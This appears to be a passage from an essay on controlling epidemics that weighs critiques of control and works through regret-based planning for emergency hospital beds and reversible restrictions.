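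Norman and Bar-Yam say that hierarchies are unsuited to fine-grained work because important details disappear as reports move upwards. This is less of a problem for an AI, which could read all 3,000 interviews and send each contact a separate instruction. The AI would still depend on what people were willing to tell it and on having enough local staff to help them. The paper offers an analogy and a general argument but no measurements, so we can't tell from it how much detail a central AI would lose.

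Local controllers sometimes do well without central control. Gershenson reports that traffic lights which adjust to the vehicles around them come close to the best possible performance in both light and heavy traffic. The comparison was with lights that did not adapt, so it does not show that local control beats a good central system. Local control is also riskier for epidemics than for traffic, because a measure that helps one region can harm another, as when AI agents that restricted travel diverted infected travellers to other states.

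### The argument that control is futile

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for the right controller at all. Stirling and Scoones (2020), in *COVID-19 and the Futility of Control in the Modern World*, argue that control exists in human affairs only in our dealings with working machines. By control they mean achieving the full intended result and nothing else, as when someone flips a light switch. Experts had expected a pandemic for decades, yet governments were unprepared and authorities failed to predict even one parameter of the disease. Sweden and Norway each found enough evidence to justify opposite policies. Stirling and Scoones conclude that stories about control mainly help powerful people keep their status.

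They want governments to aim for care instead. In farming, this means working with varied crops and landscapes rather than imposing a single crop with industrial chemicals. They also reject the idea that knowledge must always come before action. Cooks, doctors and parents learn much of what they know by acting and watching carefully, through "precautionary trial and error".

The sociologist Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, was among those who replied in Issues in Science and Technology's *Control in Crisis*. Nowotny accepts that the pandemic exposed much overconfidence but argues that control comes in degrees and depends on the situation. Even machines became safe only after enormous engineering effort and political pressure. Nowotny also considers prevention and care part of a system of control, not alternatives to it.

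Nowotny's view fits the pandemic better. Australia and New Zealand kept the virus from spreading locally for long periods, while many other countries did not. The claim that nobody had any control ignores this difference. Stirling and Scoones's definition of control is also too strict to be useful. By that standard, a doctor who cures a patient with a drug that has side effects has not controlled the disease.

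They also conclude too quickly that a system can't be controlled if it can't be predicted. A thermostat can keep a room warm without forecasting the weather, and a government can bring infections down without knowing when they will peak. The trial and error they recommend is itself a form of feedback, so it would need the same prompt measurements as any other controller.

Their warning about official claims is more convincing. In Issues in Science and Technology, an emeritus professor of science studies at Lancaster University argues that people deal with uncertainty all the time and that officials who claim to be in control create much of the distrust they face. If a government assured residents that its AI had the epidemic under control and cases then doubled, residents might be less willing to follow the next rules.

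### Whether outsiders can only disturb a social system

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec (2025) reject control for a more theoretical reason. Their work, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and treats political systems and public debate as self-producing. Such a system responds to events according to its own logic, so an outsider can "perturb" it but never instruct it. Watson and Brezovec recommend what they call attunement, which means observing how a system operates and intervening in ways that its logic can sustain.

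If a city orders infected workers to stay at home, the order might fail because many of them can't afford to lose a week's wages. An official who practised attunement would find this out and offer sick pay. Chin and colleagues answer that such methods are very close to what they call control, which includes reaching a goal indirectly through incentives and constraints. If sick pay reliably raised the share who stayed at home from 40 to 70 per cent, the city would have a means of control, even if nobody called it that.

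Chin and colleagues think they differ from Watson and Brezovec partly in emphasis, because they stress what outsiders can still do rather than what they can't. But they think that giving up the idea of control would leave no way to distinguish a city that can steer towards its goals from one that can't.

This is a good answer to the claim that control is a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec are still right that a system's own responses shape the result, as when the residents of the cautious city relaxed and partly offset the closures.

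Control can be morally objectionable even where it works. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not. Mueller quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who protested against hierarchies in which "all orders come from above, and none return". Mueller takes this to mean that feedback from the people under control should also direct the controller. These arguments favour measures that people can refuse, such as sick pay, over phone tracking and automatic fines, even if the fines would prevent somewhat more infections. They do not rule out quarantine, since an infected person who goes out puts others at risk.

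### Acting when nobody can predict what will happen

In *Issues in Science and Technology*, two University of Denver professors who agree with Stirling and Scoones point to a practical tradition called decision-making under deep uncertainty. It deals with choices for which nobody can agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described one method in a 2003 book for the RAND Corporation, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Planners test each policy in many simulated futures, then look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, even if another policy would do better in the most likely future.

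Suppose a city has to build emergency hospital beds before it knows how bad an epidemic will be. Each bed costs $100,000, and each bed missing at the peak causes $500,000 worth of harm. The table shows each plan's total cost in three possible futures. The last column gives each plan's largest regret, which is the most it could cost beyond the cheapest plan for the same future.

| Beds built | If 500 are needed | If 1,000 are needed | If 2,000 are needed | Largest regret |
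|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50 million | $300 million | $800 million | $600 million |
| 1,000 | $100 million | $100 million | $600 million | $400 million |
| 2,000 | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $150 million |

A city that wanted to limit its regret would build 2,000 beds. But if the three futures had probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, building 500 would cost $85 million on average, $115 million less than building 2,000. With the middle future still at 8 per cent, 2,000 beds would be cheapest on average only if the worst future had more than a 20 per cent chance. Fernández Salguero credits Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim with formally treating this trade-off between performance in the expected case and protection against other cases. A city that trusts these probabilities has little reason to pay for so much protection, but early in a pandemic it may have no basis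 for choosing between 2 and 20 per cent.

Spare beds also give feedback more time to work. In the simulated city without restrictions, doubling the number of beds postpones the day when hospitals fill up by one doubling time, or 11.4 days. If mild restrictions have slowed the doubling time to 58 days, the same extra beds postpone it by 58 days. Spare capacity is therefore much more useful alongside measures that slow the epidemic. But the city has to maintain the beds and train staff for them in years when nobody needs them, which makes them an obvious target for budget cuts.

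Reversible steps let a government act before it is sure. Suppose there is a one in five chance that infections from a new variant double every 5.7 days, and laboratories will know in two weeks. Two weeks of restrictions would cost $30 million. If the variant does spread that fast and the government waits, infections grow about 5.5-fold, causing $300 million of harm that the restrictions would have prevented. Waiting therefore costs $60 million on average, twice as much as acting, even though the restrictions will prove unnecessary four times out of five.

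Four false alarms for every real one would strain residents' patience. Legally lifting a measure may not undo its effects, since a restaurant that closes for two weeks may never reopen. Small steps can also be too small to learn from, because chance variation in case numbers may hide their effect.

AI can test a plan in many more simulated futures than a committee could, but the plan may still fail in one that nobody included. In the simulations by Fernández Salguero, a program searched for combinations of ten kinds of disruption that would make the planner do worse than the market, and found none. Fernández Salguero warns that the search took only 18 steps in each kind of economy, so it could easily have missed a narrow weakness. A longer search would not help if every simulated future shared a false assumption, such as that nurses will keep coming to work. General-purpose reserves give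 some protection against such omissions. Spare hospital beds, for example, are useful whatever disease patients have, as long as there are nurses to care for them.
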